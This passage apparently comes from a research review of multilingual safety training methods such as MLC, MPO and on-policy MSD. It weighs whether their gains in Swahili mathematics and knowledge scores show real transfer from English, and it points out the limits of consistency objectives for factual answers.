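Bu and colleagues define multilingual consistency broadly enough to cover any property of an answer, such as its stance on a question of values, but they trained and tested MLC only for safety. They adapted the definition from *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025), which defines consistency as giving the same output for the same question in any language. Bu and colleagues say that Lim, Aji and Cohn improved results on specific tasks by using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations towards those of its dominant language, rather than by adding a training loss.

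The safety papers offer some indirect evidence, because they also measured school mathematics and factual knowledge. MPO raised Llama's Swahili mathematics score from 40.8% to 53.6%, but ordinary SFT on the same safety data raised it to 54.0%, so the gain is weak evidence that MPO transfers reasoning from English. The results for on-policy MSD suggest transfer more strongly. It raised Qwen 3's Swahili mathematics score from 31.2% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 23.2%. But Qwen 3's Swahili knowledge score hardly changed, from 42.72% to 43.01%. Teaching a model to treat a Swahili prompt more like an English one may help it use skills it already has, without making facts it learned in English available in Swahili. MLC slightly lowered Qwen 2.5's multilingual knowledge score, so there is no sign that greater consistency on harmful prompts improves factual answers.

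Factual answers would also need a different measure of success. Two answers can agree and both be wrong, so a consistency objective could spread an English error to every other language. Some questions also have different correct answers in different places. A Swahili speaker in Tanzania who asks which number to call in an emergency needs the Tanzanian number, even if the model would give an American one in English.
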